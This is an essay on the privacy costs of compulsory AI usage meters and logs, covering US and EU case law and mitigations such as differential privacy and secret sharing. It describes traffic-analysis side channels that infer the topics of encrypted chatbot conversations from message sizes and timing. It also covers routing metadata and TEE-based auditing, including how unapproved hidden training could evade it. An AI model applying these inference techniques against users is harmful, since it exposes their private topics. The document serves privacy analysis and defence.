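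At the next level, the seven-cent request would appear as an account number, a time, 2,500 input tokens and 3,300 output tokens. Anyone who knows when a colleague used the chatbot can find the matching row and then trace the account's other requests, even though the record looks anonymous. Chen (2026) withheld the tables of individual requests behind *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* because token counts and other scores could link a row to its original conversation.

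Records that include the full text of prompts and responses reveal the most. The digital rights group EFF compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. Companies' text may include source code or a draft contract, and the hidden reasoning of a provider's model could help a rival provider train its own. In the United States, trade secrets like these can count as property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them.

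### What sizes and timing give away

Encryption hides the words that pass between a customer and a provider, but not the size and timing of the messages. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, found that size and timing can often reveal a conversation's topic. McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models with questions about whether money laundering is legal. They project that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper watching a million unrelated conversations and 100 on that topic could pick out 20 of the 100 without any false alarms.

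That projection extrapolates from a much smaller test on one topic. Google's and Amazon's models were also harder to read than most. Three defences, including random padding, lowered the detection score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on a model that was hard to protect. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

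*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an AI assistant's responses from encrypted traffic. It also cites a benchmark that identified the model in use with 97.7% accuracy. A competitor could use this to learn which AI supplier a company had chosen. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes work that identifies the AI agents a person uses and infers personal attributes from them.

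These eavesdroppers saw a long series of messages for each answer. A meter that stores only one total per answer reveals less than a log of every packet would, but the total can still be informative. McDonald and Bar Or cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the number of output tokens can reveal which language a model translated into, or which category it assigned to an input. Suppose a clinic's software writes 20 tokens about a normal scan and 400 about an abnormal one. Anyone with the token counts and the appointment times could tell which patients had abnormal scans.

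### What the choice of model gives away

Many companies save money with a router, a program that sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model depending on its content. Chen analysed 1.7 million real requests to see whether the choice of model reveals a request's subject. A router called RouteLLM sent medical questions to the expensive model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. The gap was 19 points for harassment and self-harm.

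Records of which models a person chooses reveal more as they accumulate. An observer who saw only the model choices in 20 requests from each of two people could tell a frequent asker of medical questions from someone who never asked any about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This evidence is tentative because the result fell short of the 75% target Chen had set in advance, and the AI that labelled questions as medical failed an accuracy check.

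Totals were hardly more private than itemised records. In a second comparison, an observer who knew only how many requests went to each model succeeded 72% of the time, against 74% with the full sequence. A monthly bill that lists models separately could therefore expose people almost as much as a detailed log. This complicates the Oxford proposal, which would tax each family of models at its own rate and so needs that breakdown, though only per provider.

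Employers can already get much of this information. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can store the model, time and caller for each request even when text logging is off. In an organisation that uses OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. LiteLLM, another gateway, never deletes its spending logs by default. A compulsory log would let a government see this information too, and might force companies to keep records they would otherwise delete.

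### What American law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how far the amendment would limit a requirement that cloud companies report their customers' computing. The article is mainly about training large models, but much of its argument also applies to a token meter.

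The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches mainly to help the government counts as its agent. Several courts have allowed technology companies to scan for child abuse images and report what they find, because the companies chose to scan for their own reasons. Lu thinks a law requiring cloud companies to inspect data they now avoid looking at could turn them into government agents. Collecting token counts is easier to defend because providers already do it for billing. It would be harder to argue that a provider had installed a sealed meter for its own reasons.

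The Fourth Amendment protects only what people can reasonably expect to stay private. Lu argues that encrypting data supports that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which creates no such expectation. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since paid more attention to how people actually use technology.

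People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this "third-party doctrine" to the phone numbers a customer dials. Lu concludes that usage metrics probably have no protection either, but that encrypted content probably does. A company might argue that customers consented to a search when they accepted its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether accepting those terms counts as consent.

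Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept a duty to report plain facts, such as when a job ran and how much computing it used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, because it requires an opinion. Lu thinks that forcing a company to write software that defeats its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated some code as speech and the company would be contradicting its promises to customers.

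Some scholars contest that last point because they think purely functional code is not speech. Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone ended before a court could settle the question.

According to Lu, it is fairly safe for a government to ask for token totals, but not to demand a way to decrypt prompts. Lu accepts that receiving less information would limit what regulators can do.

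### From phone records to location history

In *Carpenter v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine for some digital records. It held that police generally need a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been, even though phone companies held these as ordinary business records. The Court saw "a world of difference" between dialled numbers and an exhaustive account of someone's movements.

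The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026, after Lu's article appeared. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned two hours of location data that Google had given to the police. The Court rejected the government's arguments that this was too little data to count as a search and that users had chosen to share it. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general. The lawyer Fallon, however, points to a case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches.

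Neither federal case was about AI logs. A quarterly token total reveals about as much as the dialled numbers in *Smith*, or less. A year of time-stamped requests is closer to location history, because it shows a person's routine and may hint at what they ask about. Lu's "usage metrics" include both, though courts might now treat them differently.

The legal status of full chat histories is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, written before *Chatrie*, says their protection may depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine. EFF argues that the government must get a warrant. According to Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, OpenAI already requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what users wrote.

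### A compulsory meter in court

The closest American precedent concerns electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois. The city replaced residents' old meters with smart ones that took a reading every fifteen minutes, and it stored the readings for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. A group of them sued, saying the readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and which appliances they used.

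In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed that collecting this smart-meter data was a search. The city argued that residents shared the data voluntarily by buying electricity, but the judges answered that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all." They still found the search reasonable, partly because utility staff, not police, collected the data, and the city promised to give it to police only with a warrant or court order. The meters also helped the city restore power faster and charge less when demand was low.

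The court warned that it might decide differently if Naperville took readings more often or gave the police easier access to them. A log of every AI request could lead to a different ruling, since a busy user may send dozens of requests in fifteen minutes, the interval between Naperville's readings. A monthly total would be far less detailed than Naperville's data, which included nearly 3,000 readings per home each month.

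The comparison is limited because the judges gave special weight to the privacy of the home, whereas an AI meter would sit in a data centre and often count office work. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states. Still, it suggests to legislators that an agency other than the police should hold the records, and that the police should need a warrant to see them.

### European rulings on blanket retention

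The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly objected to laws that make companies store records about everybody in case the police need them later. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep data about their customers' communications for six months to two years. Although the companies did not have to store what people said or wrote, the Court found the intrusion serious because records of whom people contact, when and from where can reveal a great deal about their private lives.

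*Tele2 Sverige* (2016) extended the objection to national laws that require general retention to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed governments to order general retention in response to a serious threat to national security, provided that the order is temporary and a court or independent body can review it. In a 2024 case about the French anti-piracy agency Hadopi, the Court also allowed governments to make companies keep everyone's IP addresses for investigating ordinary offences, but only if the companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

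Most of these rulings interpret EU rules for phone and internet services, which may not cover chatbots. But the 2014 decision rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a law that made providers keep every user's time-stamped requests for years could be challenged on the same grounds. A treaty verifier could cite national security, but a permanent log would be hard to justify under an exception for temporary orders. Totals per provider should be safe from such challenges because they contain no personal data. The AI Act's six-month rule for logs is also easier to defend, because it covers only high-risk systems.

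### Logs put to new uses

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI's policy had been to remove erased conversations within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

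The duty to keep new logs ended that September. But the court also ordered OpenAI, as *Your ChatGPT History Is Not Private* describes, to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations from people who had no part in the lawsuit, with names and other direct identifiers removed.

No government agency asked for these logs. A metering law that required records to be deleted after a month would face the same risk from private lawsuits, unless it also barred courts from ordering the records kept or disclosed.

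Police demands for a record can grow quickly once investigators know it exists. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. In July 2025 Google moved this location data from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Demands for AI chats may be starting to grow in a similar way. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history became public in autumn 2025, Best Lawyers reports.

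### Ways to reveal less

A meter inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep prompts private if the TEE is secure, but it doesn't limit what the reported numbers reveal, so the authority should also request as few of them as it can. A single total per provider across all models is safer than totals broken down by customer or model. Chen tested several ways to hide the pattern in routing records while keeping the records, and none fully protected individuals.

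The meter could also add random noise to a total before reporting it. In the usual method, called differential privacy, the size of the noise depends on the most that one customer can add to the total and on a number, ε, that sets the strength of the protection:

typical noise = largest use by one customer / ε

When the privacy parameter ε is 1, adding or removing any one customer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. If a provider handles a trillion tokens a month and no customer uses more than 10 million, the typical noise added to the monthly total is 10 million tokens, or 0.001%, which is small enough for tax purposes. If the same noise were added to the token count on a customer's bill for 5 million tokens, it would usually be larger than the count itself.

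Noise is less useful for hiding companies. If one customer uses 10 billion tokens, hiding that customer's usage takes a thousand times as much noise, or 1% of the total. Hiding a provider with half the national market would take so much noise that the national figure would be worthless. The protection also weakens with every report, because an observer can average out the noise across reports.

Short retention limits how much a thief or a court can obtain. A provider that deletes request records after a week never holds more than about 2% of a year's records. A verifier can still check usage if it picks its samples within that week. Tax offices often look back several years, but they could keep the totals without the detailed records.

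Split access means that no single body can read the records alone, as with the Clipper chip's divided keys. The same idea can produce a national total without revealing any company's share. Suppose three providers handled 58, 13 and 46 trillion tokens. Each sends the tax office a random number from 0 to 999, and sends the statistics office the number that brings the sum of the two to its true figure once any thousands are dropped. Each office adds up the numbers it receives, and the two results together, again dropping any thousands, give the total of 117 trillion.

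| Provider's true figure | Sent to the tax office | Sent to the statistics office |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 720 | 338 |
| 13 | 339 | 674 |
| 46 | 81 | 965 |
| **Sum, ignoring thousands** | **140** | **977** |

The two sums add up to 1,117, and dropping the thousand gives the correct total, 117. Each office sees only random-looking numbers for each provider. The protection fails if the two offices compare their lists, so it works better between rival states than between two agencies of one government. The method also doesn't stop a provider from starting with a false figure.

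### Whether a private meter would stay private

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that verification and privacy need not conflict. It mainly proposes checking how a data centre handles requests instead of reading them. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

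Every request would have to pass through an approved program that applies safety filters, controls access and writes an audit log. The program would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so an auditor could confirm that it was the approved version without seeing any prompts. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second private system would decide how to respond. For an age limit, an outside company could confirm that a user was old enough, so neither the provider nor the auditor would have to link the user's identity to the conversation.

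Gloria Z also expects commercial demand to help. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed AI services meant to prove to customers that the companies can't see their data, and much of the same technology would work for an auditor. The method could even be used to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

According to the essay, TEEs still leave auditors dependent on the chipmakers and don't stop an owner from also running unapproved software. If a data centre with 10,000 chips diverted 1% of its capacity to such software, it could do 10^24 operations of hidden training in about 100 days. Trade secrets are another open problem, because an auditor may be unable to judge whether the program follows the rules if the company keeps parts of it secret.

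Better security would not reassure opponents who fear that a government would later change the approved program. A filter that blocks questions about nerve gas could also block questions about a protest, without anyone reading a prompt. Google built its location database to give people a diary of their travels, and the growth in warrants for that data supports this fear.

Publishing the program's source and every update would at least let people see a new filter and object before it took effect, which they could not do with the secret court orders behind the NSA's phone-records programme. Publication helps only where people are free to object and courts or voters can stop the change. Adding a filter to a program that already reads the text is also much easier than adding one to a device that can send only 136 bytes a month.

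Legal limits on the use of records can also weaken. US law makes tax returns confidential but allows exceptions, and in April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to use one to give immigration authorities the addresses of certain people. Judges have disagreed about whether that was lawful. A token tax that required a record for each customer would give the same agency information about people's AI use that it could share, whereas a tax based on each provider's total would not.
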